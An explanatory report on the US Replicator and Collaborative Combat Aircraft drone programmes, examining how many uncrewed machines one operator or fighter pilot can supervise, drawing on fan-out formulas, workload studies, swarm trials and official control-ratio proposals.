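# Operator shortages and one-to-many control in Replicator and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

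## What Replicator and Collaborative Combat Aircraft are

Replicator and Collaborative Combat Aircraft are two American military programmes to put large numbers of uncrewed weapons into service. Replicator began in August 2023 as a two-year drive by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines in the air, on the water and underwater. Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly with its crewed fighters. The hardware has little in common. A soldier can carry some Replicator drones in a backpack, while a CCA costs up to about $30 million. But both programmes rest on the assumption that one person will direct or supervise several machines at once. This is called one-to-many control, and the number of machines per person is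 the control ratio.

### Why the Pentagon wants numbers

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who launched Replicator, presented it as an answer to the size of China's military, which has "more ships, more missiles, more forces" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *DOD Replicator Initiative*, 2026). The model was Ukraine, which has offset Russia's larger forces with cheap drones, using as many as 10,000 a month by some observers' estimates.

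According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon planners expect three benefits from large numbers of cheap machines. Losing any one machine matters less when combat power isn't concentrated in a few expensive ships and aircraft. A force that is spread out is harder to find and destroy. And the enemy spends more to shoot down a machine than the United States spent to buy it. If it takes a $1 million missile to bring down a $100,000 drone, the defender spends $900,000 more than the attacker loses on every successful shot, and eventually runs short of missiles.

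The Pentagon calls such machines "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing them. The word describes a commander's tolerance for loss more than a type of machine, so it covers both scouting drones that may not return and drones that destroy themselves by flying into their targets. Its definition was disputed from the start. Hicks and Sherman recall in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026) that at Replicator's first steering meeting, one military service wanted a definition that would not clash with its other modernisation plans. The word fits a CCA less well because a $30 million jet is a substantial loss, although one of the two models descends from an Air Force research project with "attritable" in its name.

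An attritable machine has no one on board to be killed if it is lost, but using it still takes someone's time. The Congressional Research Service lists two staffing questions among the open issues for Congress: how many people thousands of uncrewed systems would need, and which other jobs those people would have to be taken from.

### Replicator from 2023 to 2026

Hicks announced Replicator at a defence industry conference on 28 August 2023, with the goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months. The fullest public account of what followed comes from Hicks, who founded the initiative, and Sherman, her speechwriter. They are proud of Replicator, and they describe specifically how it worked. It created no new office or budget line, and nobody had chosen the systems when it launched. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines kept running their own purchases.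 The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, coordinated the work, while a steering group that Hicks chaired with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cleared obstacles. The whole effort was to cost about $1 billion over two years.

Hicks approved a first group of systems in December 2023. The Pentagon named a few of them in May 2024, weeks before the first deliveries. Hicks approved a second group that summer, with more emphasis on software that would let different machines work together. The Pentagon gave some details of this group in November, and by then more than 30 companies had won contracts.

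Most of the list is still secret. Officials have confirmed some systems by name, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that circles until it has a target and then dives into it; Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X aerial drones; and Performance Drone Works' C-100, a small drone. The Congressional Research Service adds two reported selections, Anduril's undersea vehicle Dive-LD and Fortem's DroneHunter F700. These systems are too different for Replicator to have a single control ratio. An undersea vehicle is out of radio contact for most of its voyage and has to operate autonomously, while a soldier using a small drone may want to watch its camera feed the whole time.

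A second effort, Replicator 2, began in September 2024 and focused on defence against small drones. A separate task force took it over in August 2025. The rest of this history covers the original effort.

August 2025 was also the deadline, and Replicator appears to have fielded hundreds of machines by then instead of thousands. The public evidence is consistent but thin. A former DIU officer said that forces had received "hundreds" of systems by the time he left in June 2025, and that "thousands more" were on contract. The Congressional Research Service also relies on one former official, possibly the same man. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the programme seemed to have fielded only hundreds and that the exact number is classified. It is therefore fairly safe to say there was a shortfall, but its size is uncertain. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write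 that they do not know whether industry delivered the rest in time, and that the forces may have reached the goal since.

Only part of the explanation is public. Current and former officials told The Washington Times about turf wars inside the Pentagon and older defence firms that thought DIU favoured Silicon Valley newcomers. Hicks and Sherman offer no reason for a missed deadline, and write that Replicator was on track when they left. They do describe funding problems. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late, and for 2025 it passed only a stopgap, which largely freezes spending at its existing level.

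In November 2025 the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times that Replicator's entire portfolio had moved from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within US Special Operations Command, the headquarters for elite units such as the Navy SEALs. Marine Lieutenant General Francis Donovan became DAWG's director. The stated aim was to buy and field drones for specific missions more quickly. A month later Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, called Replicator "very much alive" and said his forces were exercising with it.

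A larger reorganisation followed on 30 September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic weapons across all the services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to have "service-like authorities" and to link buying drones with using them in combat. Creating the command requires legislation, and the target date is 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it, led by DIU director Owen West and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In an open letter in October, summarised in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the two promised to move purchasing decisions and money down to front-line units and to judge success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a working solution.

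Vincent's report of the speech does not mention DAWG, so Replicator's place under the new command is unclear. Hegseth said that each military department was phasing in new job specialties for autonomous warfare, because the forces need career paths for the people who will do this work. The Pentagon was still setting up these specialties three years after it launched Replicator, a programme for thousands of machines.

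### Collaborative Combat Aircraft from 2024 to 2026

The Air Force eventually wants around 1,000 CCAs of various types to accompany the F-22, the F-35 and the future F-47. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, they are meant to carry out strikes, reconnaissance, jamming and other electronic warfare with minimal direction from the pilots they fly with.

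Five companies competed for the first batch, which the Air Force calls Increment 1: Anduril, General Atomics, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April 2024 the Air Force kept Anduril and General Atomics. General Atomics first flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. The Y marks a prototype; the production models are the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026. General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and flights resumed in May with corrected software.

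Both companies won production contracts on 17 June 2026, after the Air Force had reopened the competition to all five. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026), the contracts cover three lots and at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said in June that the Air Force would order the first lot as soon as the 2027 budget was approved. It had requested $996.5 million in that budget to begin buying the aircraft. It is separately buying the software that flies the missions, and expects to choose one supplier by summer 2027.

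In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the service intended to have at least 500 CCAs by 2032, doing many of the missions that crewed fighters do today, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports. Given the June figure, the Air Force would have to more than triple a fleet of 150 in two or three years. Meink stated this goal in a conference speech, so it deserves less weight than the contracts.

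These totals come without a firm date for entry into service. The closest substitute is a software deadline, which requires the winning company to meet the Air Force's standard for initial operating capability by summer 2027. Initial operating capability is the point at which a first unit can use the aircraft in real operations. Fielding a working squadron could still be delayed after the software meets that standard, so "before the end of the decade" is about as precise as the public record allows.

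Testing has still moved quickly. *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force took delivery of a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September. In October an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time. At the start of December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile in a test; earlier flights had carried only inert ones. The launch shows that the aircraft can release the weapon, but not who chooses the target or how many of these aircraft a pilot will have to look after. The purchase ratio, the number of CCAs the Air Force buys for each crewed fighter, need not equal the control ratio.

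### Steering, tasking and watching

A person can control an uncrewed machine by steering it, giving it tasks, or watching it while able to intervene. These methods differ in what the person has to decide and how long the machine can operate without them.

Steering means the person decides each movement. Someone who flies a small racing drone through video goggles has to steer constantly, because the drone could hit a tree if they look away for two seconds.

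Tasking means that the person states a result and leaves the movements to software. Examples of tasks are "search that stretch of coast" and "stay thirty kilometres ahead of me and report any radar". Two layers of software replace the pilot's manual control. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and on its route. Mission autonomy turns the task into manoeuvres, sensor settings and, where the task calls for it, proposed attacks. The person is busy while choosing and giving the task, and then has some time for other things.

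Watching means that the machine already has its task and will carry on unless the person stops it. The person might call it home, change its route or forbid an attack. This takes few actions, but the person has to notice a problem while there is still time to stop it. In the April crash, a supervisor with an abort button could probably have done little about a wrong figure for the aircraft's weight seconds after take-off.

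One flight can involve all of these. An operator may task a drone, watch it for an hour, and take over the steering when something goes wrong. The mix determines how many drones one person can control. Steering occupies the eyes and hands, so someone steering can handle about one drone. Tasking and watching leave gaps in which the operator can attend to other drones.

An uncrewed aircraft can still need its own crew on the ground. The MQ-9 Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drone, is operated by a pilot and a sensor operator at a ground station over a satellite link. Its autopilot means the pilot does not have to fly by hand for the whole of a long mission, but each Reaper has a dedicated crew for as long as it is in the air, plus relief crews. At two people per aircraft, five hundred CCAs in the air would occupy a thousand people at any moment, not counting relief crews.

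The Air Force designed the CCA to fly without a dedicated operator, since the person in charge is meant to be a fighter pilot who already has an aircraft to fly and perhaps a battle to fight. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, explains that F-22s will be the first jets whose pilots act as airborne "quarterbacks" for CCAs. In the October test, one F-22 pilot tasked one CCA, an FQ-44, by giving it what Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, calls "high-level directives". The test supports the claim that a pilot can task a CCA from a cockpit, but it doesn't show how many CCAs one pilot could manage.

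### Formal and effective authority

Handing tasks to a machine also changes who makes decisions, and official descriptions tend to blur the distinction between formal and effective authority. Formal authority is a person's right to decide, granted by rules and orders. Effective authority belongs to whichever person or machine makes the decision in practice, given the time and information available.

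In a hypothetical case, a fighter pilot supervises three CCAs under orders that only the pilot may approve an attack. The software on one CCA labels a distant radar contact as an enemy fighter and requests permission to fire. The pilot is turning hard to avoid a missile, has five seconds to answer, and can see the label but not the radar data behind it. The pilot approves the attack. The pilot held formal authority throughout, but effective authority lay mostly with the software that found and labeled the contact, because the pilot had no means of reaching a different answer. With two minutes and access to the radar data, the pilot would regain effective authority under the same orders.

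Control over a shot can pass from the pilot to other people as well as to software. An engineer or staff officer decided, perhaps years earlier, that the request would stay on the screen for five seconds, and what the aircraft would do if no answer came. Someone else decided that the pilot would supervise three CCAs instead of one. These people may never have had formal authority over the shot.

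## How many machines one person can supervise

Estimates of how many uncrewed machines one person can supervise range from about four to more than a hundred. They differ mostly because of how much attention each machine needs from the person, and how often. A short formula from robotics relates these needs to the number of machines per person and shows what someone gives up as that number rises.

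### Fan-out

Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed the formula in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long its user could neglect it (*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*). Olsen and Wood defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once, and described how to measure it (*Fan-out*). Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues explained the reasoning in full (*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, 2005).

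One estimate of how many machines a person can supervise needs only two quantities. Neglect time is how long the operator can expect to ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it to bring its performance back up.

Suppose the operator has just finished dealing with one robot. It will now manage without help for its neglect time, and the operator can use those seconds on other robots, each of which takes one interaction time. The number of other robots that fit into the gap is therefore the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the original robot gives the fan-out:

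N = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention, the operator can attend to three others while it runs, and so can manage four in all. With a fifth, the operator would get back to the first robot 20 seconds late every round.

Rearranging the formula gives the neglect time that a chosen control ratio requires, which is at least the interaction time × (N − 1). Suppose a pilot needs 15 seconds to check an aircraft, read its proposed action and give it an instruction, and each aircraft flies at 270 metres a second, a little faster than an airliner cruises. These are round numbers for illustration, since the real ones for a CCA are not public.

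| Aircraft per pilot | Shortest neglect time | Distance each flies between checks | Time per check if neglect time stays at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 seconds | 4 km | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 8 km | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 45 seconds | 12 km | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 105 seconds | 28 km | 4 seconds |

With eight aircraft, the pilot leaves each one unattended for 105 seconds, during which it flies about 28 kilometres. An enemy jet approaching head-on at the same speed would get about 57 kilometres closer in that time.

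The last column shows the other way to reach the same ratio, which is to spend less time on each aircraft. If nobody trusts the aircraft alone for more than 30 seconds, a pilot with eight of them has about four seconds for each. Raising the control ratio therefore means giving each aircraft less attention or letting it act unsupervised for longer, unless better software or displays let the pilot do the same job in less time. Either way, the software gradually gains effective authority even though the pilot's orders don't change.

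The simple formula holds for identical machines doing unrelated jobs. Crandall and colleagues extended it to mixed groups, where each machine's neglect time must be at least as long as the interaction times of all the others combined. The machine with the shortest neglect time can then set the limit for the whole group. If one of the eight aircraft can go only 20 seconds without attention, while the other seven can still go 105, the pilot has time for only that aircraft and one other.

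Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, and distracted the students with sums or a second robot to see how the first robot's performance decayed. Robots that followed a list of waypoints worked at about 40 per cent of capacity after 30 seconds alone. Robots that took instructions only to the next junction had more or less stopped making progress by then. More junctions and more clutter shortened the neglect time further.

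Someone also has to choose the "acceptable level" in the definition. If a designer sets a lower standard, neglect time gets longer and the same person can supervise more machines, even though neither the person nor the machines have improved. A control ratio therefore means little unless the performance standard is stated with it.

Crandall and colleagues also tested whether measurements on single robots could predict how a team would perform. They asked 24 people to run three robots each, collecting goals in a maze. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complicated ones, people finished sooner than predicted because they reduced their workload by parking the robots in different parts of the maze and ignoring any robot with no goal nearby. This strategy is sensible when an ignored robot just sits in a corridor, but an ignored jet keeps burning fuel and may fly towards an enemy trying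 to shoot it down.

### Machines that wait for attention

An operator with the maximum number of aircraft the fan-out formula allows has no spare time. The pilot with eight aircraft spends 15 seconds on each, which fills the whole 120-second round. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A 70 per cent limit would allow the same pilot five aircraft.

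Cummings and Mitchell raise a further problem, which is that machines do not need help in a tidy rotation. Two may need it at once, and then one of them has to wait in a queue. Or the operator may not notice that a machine needs help. This second kind of delay comes from a loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. Adding both kinds of delay to the bottom of the fraction gives the corrected formula:

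N = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time here is the sum of the delays caused by queues and by the operator's lost awareness. It excludes the seconds an operator spends thinking about a problem and sending a command, which already count as interaction time.

Even modest waits greatly reduce fan-out. In the eight-aircraft example, adding 20 seconds of waiting to each 15-second interaction cuts it from eight to four (105 / 35 + 1). Supervising eight would then require each aircraft to operate unattended for 245 seconds, or about 66 kilometres. Cummings and Mitchell present even the figure corrected for waiting as only an upper bound.

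Researchers estimated the size of the effect with twelve volunteers. Most were serving or trainee officers, and none had flown drones on operations. Each supervised four identical simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their own routes, and the volunteer replanned after unexpected events, of which there were seven in an easy half-hour session and thirteen in a hard one. The planning software came in four versions. The simplest was a table of text, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the volunteer vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

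Unnoticed problems caused a mean of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. In the hard sessions, counting these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest cut came with the version that fired automatically. The worst results came with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Volunteers using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

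Only three people used each version of the software, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. The simulation also compressed a strike of several hours into 30 minutes, so problems arose faster than they normally would. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all delay in the easy sessions and 72 per cent in the hard ones. This finding is more reliable than the ranking, because there is no obvious reason for it to depend on the details of one interface.

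### Three or four aircraft, handled one at a time

When the operator has to deal with each aircraft separately, the practical limit tends to come out at three or four.

The Air Force had reason to study this early because demand for drone patrols was growing faster than its supply of pilots. McGrogan and Schneider (2011) modelled one pilot flying several MQ-1B Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in their Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*. They used software to simulate the pilot's tasks through a mission, score the mental and physical demands of each, and add up the scores with an allowance for tasks that interfered with each other. With feedback from serving drone pilots, they set the saturation threshold at 60, above which a pilot's performance may suffer if the load lasts.

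On a quiet mission with one or two aircraft, the modelled pilot had a workload score below 25 for 91 per cent of the time and never reached saturation. On a quiet mission with four aircraft, the score was above 60 for 21 per cent of the time. When McGrogan and Schneider added fast-changing events, the score regularly passed 100 because of overlapping tasks and communications.

These predictions are for a drone that needed a great deal of handling, so the pattern matters more today than the exact percentages. The pilot has almost nothing to do for long stretches, which makes adding aircraft look easy, but then many tasks arrive at once. A control ratio based on the average workload will fail at those peaks. Radio calls cause similar peaks in the cockpit. *Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) modelled a fighter pilot controlling three drones and found that the pilot's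 workload passed 60 when calls came in.

In the NASA study *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had fifteen active-duty drone pilots each fly one, three and five simulated aircraft in separate 40-minute sessions. The aircraft behaved like Reapers in busy Californian airspace. The pilots had to send them to circle over a series of sites for four or five minutes each and steer them clear of other traffic when an alarm sounded.

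The pilots kept a safe distance from traffic in 99 per cent of the study's planned conflicts. They failed in none of 86 conflicts when controlling one aircraft, one of 90 when controlling three and two of 89 when controlling five. Only one of the three failures came from reacting too late. When two aircraft had conflicts at the same moment, pilots usually dealt first with the one already selected on the display. They took about 30 seconds to move the other, twice as long as when only one aircraft had a conflict.

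Pilots wasted more time as they controlled more aircraft. With one aircraft, they let it circle for an average of 16 seconds longer than the task required. The overrun was 76 seconds with three aircraft and 214 with five. Pilots still completed more tasks in total, rising from 2.9 with one aircraft to 9.3 with three (3.1 per aircraft) and 12.7 with five (2.5 per aircraft). The third aircraft was worthwhile, but the fourth and fifth added only about 1.7 tasks each.

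The difference was due to the alarms. An alarm alerted the pilot to approaching traffic, but none sounded when an aircraft had finished its task or could safely return to its route, so pilots had to remember or happen to notice. This is a milder form of Cummings and Mitchell's unnoticed problem. Good alarms can protect an operator with five aircraft only from the dangers that a designer foresaw.

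The pilots told Monk and colleagues that three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage. Their opinion agrees with the measurements, though people are poor judges of their own workload. Major Robert Pluneda, an Air Force physiologist quoted by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, says crews often fail to recognise when their workload peaks and cannot accurately recall every demanding moment afterwards.

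*Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a review for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, puts the limit for one person at 16 craft if the person only picks destinations, 7 for moderately complex piloting or missions, and 4 for complex craft of different kinds. These limits are less authoritative than they look. Nobody had studied how many spacecraft one astronaut could fly, so the reviewer relied on studies of air traffic controllers and drone operators and ran no new experiment.

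The figure of 16 comes mainly from an experiment in redirecting cruise missiles, which need very little piloting. The 7 comes from Cummings's research on wait times. The reviewer probably meant the 2008 experiment, in which volunteers had four aircraft each, so the 7 would be a calculation. The 4 comes from simulations by Ruff's team, in which software that could make mistakes helped people control several drones. Cummings objected that Ruff's volunteers had a much more demanding piloting task. The three figures are therefore more useful for ranking the tasks by difficulty than for setting a limit for any particular aircraft.

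One experiment in the review tested the number of machines separately from the difficulty of the job. Eight air traffic controllers worked through simulations with 6, 12 or 18 aircraft. The researchers then held the number at 12 and made the work more complicated, for example by having pilots miss instructions. Performance varied with complexity but showed no clear trend with the number of aircraft.

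### A hundred machines

If complexity matters more than the number of machines, one person should be able to supervise many machines that rarely need attention. Tests of delivery drones and military swarms suggest the same.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, worked with the drone-delivery company Wing. Six pilots did something close to their normal job, watching simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth for an hour at a time. In one session each pilot had about 25 to 30 drones in the air, and in the other 80 to 100. Crewed aircraft flew into the area, and towards the end the weather turned bad enough that the pilots were expected to pause the service. Heart monitors, eye trackers and other sensors fed an estimate of each pilot's workload on a scale of 0 to 100, where 60 marks overload. (McGrogan and Schneider's 60 belongs to a different scale.)

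Estimated overall workload did not differ significantly between the sessions and mostly stayed in the normal range. The pilots also remained well aware of the situation. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the results debunk the theory that more aircraft mean worse performance.

That claim is too strong, because six people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. All six also controlled the smaller number of drones first, so practice may have hidden some of the extra load from the larger number. The company that supplied the drones' simulator and the pilots' display was a partner in the research, and its business depends on high control ratios. The result could still be correct, but it is preliminary. The team planned a second phase to vary factors it expected to cause trouble, such as the size of the area and how much the terrain differs across it, but it does not appear to have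 published any results from that phase.

The finding is also consistent with fan-out. If each interaction takes 15 seconds, supervising a hundred drones requires a neglect time of about 25 minutes. A drone that takes off, delivers its parcel, avoids obstacles and lands without help can easily meet that. Its pilot monitors the airspace and a weather report, which are much the same whether 30 or 90 drones are flying.

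DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested large numbers of robots outdoors in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which aimed to give small infantry units up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. It held six field experiments from 2017 to 2021, the last at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, Tennessee (ASDNews, 2021). At that last experiment, Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of one team's "swarm commander", using body sensors and a similar estimate of overload (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). Another OFFSET team examined whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles at the same event (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

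The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked from a mission plan and a set of prepared "plays", as in American football. The commander picked a play, adapted it to the circumstances and sent it to many vehicles at once. The vehicles' software then worked out their movements. More than a hundred vehicles, most of them flying drones, operated at the same time. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explained that workload rose while the commander was preparing a play and dropped sharply after the commander sent it. Launching the mission plan barely changed the workload because it took only one button press.

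The commander often crossed the overload threshold but completed the missions. According to Adams, the peaks lasted three to five minutes and tended to come in stressful conditions, such as winds of 29 miles an hour. When Adams asked afterwards, the commander denied ever feeling unable to continue.

The trials show convincingly that one person can direct a hundred machines outdoors, with poor communications and real breakdowns. They are weaker evidence that people in general can do so, because the measurements come from a development team's own commander, who knew the system well, rather than from a sample of soldiers. Three to five minutes is also a long time in a fight, since an aircraft flying at 270 metres a second would cover 49 to 81 kilometres.

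Much of the achievement came from software that handled routine tasks. The drones' batteries lasted about 20 minutes, while missions lasted about three hours. With a hundred drones in the air, a commander recalling each one manually would have had to do so every 12 seconds on average. Instead, a drone with a low battery requested a replacement and flew home without involving the commander.

The ratio of one person to a hundred machines counts only the commander. It leaves out the rest of the team, whose work in the field, Adams recalled, ranged from charging batteries and setting out robots to fixing code on the spot. Space was also a constraint. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown (2023) studied how vehicles packed into a small launch area blocked one another and failed to complete their tasks. Reducing the commander's workload would not have solved this problem.

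### What moves the limit

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The OFFSET commander had a hundred machines but gave orders to groups, so the demand on the commander's attention depended on the number of groups needing a decision. The Defense Intelligence Agency's review likewise counts swarms instead of vehicles. The distinction also matters for small numbers of machines. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) describes an Army troop with 11 drones, three of which shared swarm software that let one soldier fly all three. Those three need little more attention than a single drone if they always move together, but they count as three if they split up to look at different things.

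Supervising a mix of machines is harder when the person has to remember what each type can do, which is why the review's limit is lowest for craft of different kinds. In OFFSET, one commander exceeded this limit with wheeled and flying robots because using plays meant not having to drive each vehicle. Replicator's drones come from many companies, so the load on their operators will depend heavily on whether similar software controls all of them or each has its own screen.

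Contested conditions reduce the number of machines one person can supervise by more than either formula suggests. Fan-out assumes that machines need help independently of one another. That is roughly true in peacetime, when one engine fault is mostly unrelated to the next. But an enemy who jams a radio frequency or switches on a missile radar affects many machines at once. If all eight aircraft in the example need attention at the same time, the last one waits 105 seconds, even if the pilot notices every alarm and wastes no time. In a NASA simulation with no enemy, pilots took twice as long over the second of two simultaneous conflicts.

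The number of machines one person supervises may change during a fight, as some are lost and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes in a small online experiment. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of swarms of 4 to 24 drones, in which one drone vanished, and asked what colour it had been. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, accuracy fell below its level for swarms of the same size that had not jumped. After small reductions, people went on reporting the higher workload for a while. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial, since software could report a missing drone and real operators spend more of their effort on giving tasks and handling surprises. Still, the results give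 reason to doubt that someone who copes with twelve machines after a gradual build-up would cope equally well if suddenly handed all twelve.

The type of decision probably matters most. A Wing pilot who is unsure can pause the service, and the worst result is usually a late delivery. An aircraft within range of enemy missiles can't pause, so a slow answer can affect what happens to it. Choosing a new destination for a cruise missile in flight takes little time, and one person might do it for 16 of them. Approving an attack takes longer if the pilot is to judge the target as well as the route. If it takes 60 seconds instead of 15, the fan-out for aircraft that can manage alone for 105 seconds falls from 8 to 2.75, so a pilot who could supervise eight aircraft along their routes can properly supervise only two when approving attacks.

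## How many aircraft one fighter pilot is expected to control

The Air Force keeps secret the exact number of CCAs it expects one fighter pilot to control. Officials, a think tank and a manufacturer have suggested figures from two to eight per fighter. In the publicly reported test flights with an F-22, the pilot controlled one drone.

### Where the figure of 1,000 came from

In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said he had told his planners to assume a fleet of 1,000 CCAs. Rosenberg reports in *Aiming high* that this figure came from assigning two CCAs to each of 200 planned new fighters and each of 300 F-35s.

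Kendall told reporters afterwards that the number was "somewhat arbitrary". His staff needed a figure for planning how to organise units, how much training space to set aside and how to keep the aircraft supplied. He did not know what the final fleet or ratio would be. He wanted at least two CCAs working with each fighter, and more if the technology allowed it. The figure of two per fighter was therefore an assumption in the calculation, and nothing in his account suggests that it came from measuring what pilots can handle.

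The total is still in use, but the reasoning behind it is out of date. The new fighter in Kendall's sum is now the F-47, and Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) gives 2028 as the expected date of its first flight. The Air Force told Congress in October 2025 that pairing the F-35 with CCAs was "an emerging consideration", according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. The first fighter to control CCAs will be the F-22, which wasn't in the sum.

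Even a firm purchase ratio would be a poor guide to the control ratio. Suppose four fighters take off with eight CCAs, which matches a purchase ratio of two. Each pilot could control two CCAs, or one pilot could control all eight while the other three concentrate on fighting. If the enemy shoots down two of the fighters, the two surviving pilots might have to control four CCAs each. The control ratio can also be lower than the purchase ratio, because some CCAs will be waiting on the ground to replace losses. A force that buys four per fighter may only ever fly two per fighter.

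The newer target of 500 CCAs by 2032 also does not determine how many each pilot would control. That total could supply two each to 250 fighters, or eight each to about 62.

### Proposals from two to eight

Kendall's figures varied. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, he and other Air Force leaders had suggested between two and five CCAs per fighter since 2022, with two looking most likely. *AFA 2024* (Rosenberg, 2024) reports that he told reporters in September 2024 that he had started with three to five and that the service was now talking about "bigger numbers than that". In the 2023 speech, however, he started from two. Perhaps the 2023 figure was a minimum for planners and the 2024 figure a range for combat.

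Coverage of Kendall since he left office has linked him to a lower ratio, 3:1. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, cites that coverage for the low end of a published range of 3:1 to 8:1. He adds that it is not entirely clear how many CCAs the Air Force currently expects one person to manage.

The Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank belonging to the Air & Space Forces Association, proposed a higher number early on. A Mitchell paper from late 2022 suggested six or seven CCAs per fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The institute exists to promote air power and wants a larger Air Force, which gives it a general reason to favor large formations. It sells no aircraft, and its stated policy is not to advocate for specific companies or their products.

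Lockheed Martin has suggested the highest number and has the most to gain from it. In October 2024 its chief executive, Jim Taiclet, told investors about technology for controlling up to eight CCAs from an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*. Lockheed builds the F-22 and the F-35, and a fighter that can lead eight drones is worth more to the Air Force than one that can lead two. The company also hoped to sell the drones themselves. It had lost the first CCA competition to Anduril and General Atomics that April but meant to bid for the next batch, and Taiclet thought it would be "most competitive" there because it could show that it was already able to control such aircraft.

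| Date | Who | CCAs per fighter | What the figure described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Mitchell Institute | 6 or 7 | A think tank's recommendation |
| March 2023 | Frank Kendall | At least 2 | A planning assumption used to size the fleet |
| September 2024 | Frank Kendall | 3 to 5, then "bigger numbers" | CCAs operating with each crewed aircraft |
| September 2024 | John Clark, Lockheed Martin | 4 to 8 | What a cockpit control system should make possible |
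| October 2024 and January 2025 | Jim Taiclet, Lockheed Martin | Up to 8 | What the company says an F-35 can control |
| After January 2025 | Frank Kendall | 3 | A ratio from coverage of him as a former secretary |

Taiclet's figure may be accurate despite the commercial motive, but he did not make clear what it means. In January 2025 he said that Lockheed could "already" control up to eight drones from an F-35, and that it had shown this to the Air Force secretary some months before. He did not say whether the eight were real or simulated, what they were doing, or how busy the pilot was. He said the F-35 was suitable because of its data processing, storage and connection to the cloud. Those features might let the aircraft exchange messages with eight drones, or many more, without giving the pilot any more time to think about each one.

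Clark, who then ran Lockheed's Skunk Works design division, spoke of a pilot who has to fly a fighter "and still interact with four to eight CCAs", and do it effectively. He was describing the purpose of a control station that the company was showing to reporters at a conference, not the result of a test.

### Simple autonomy and too much data

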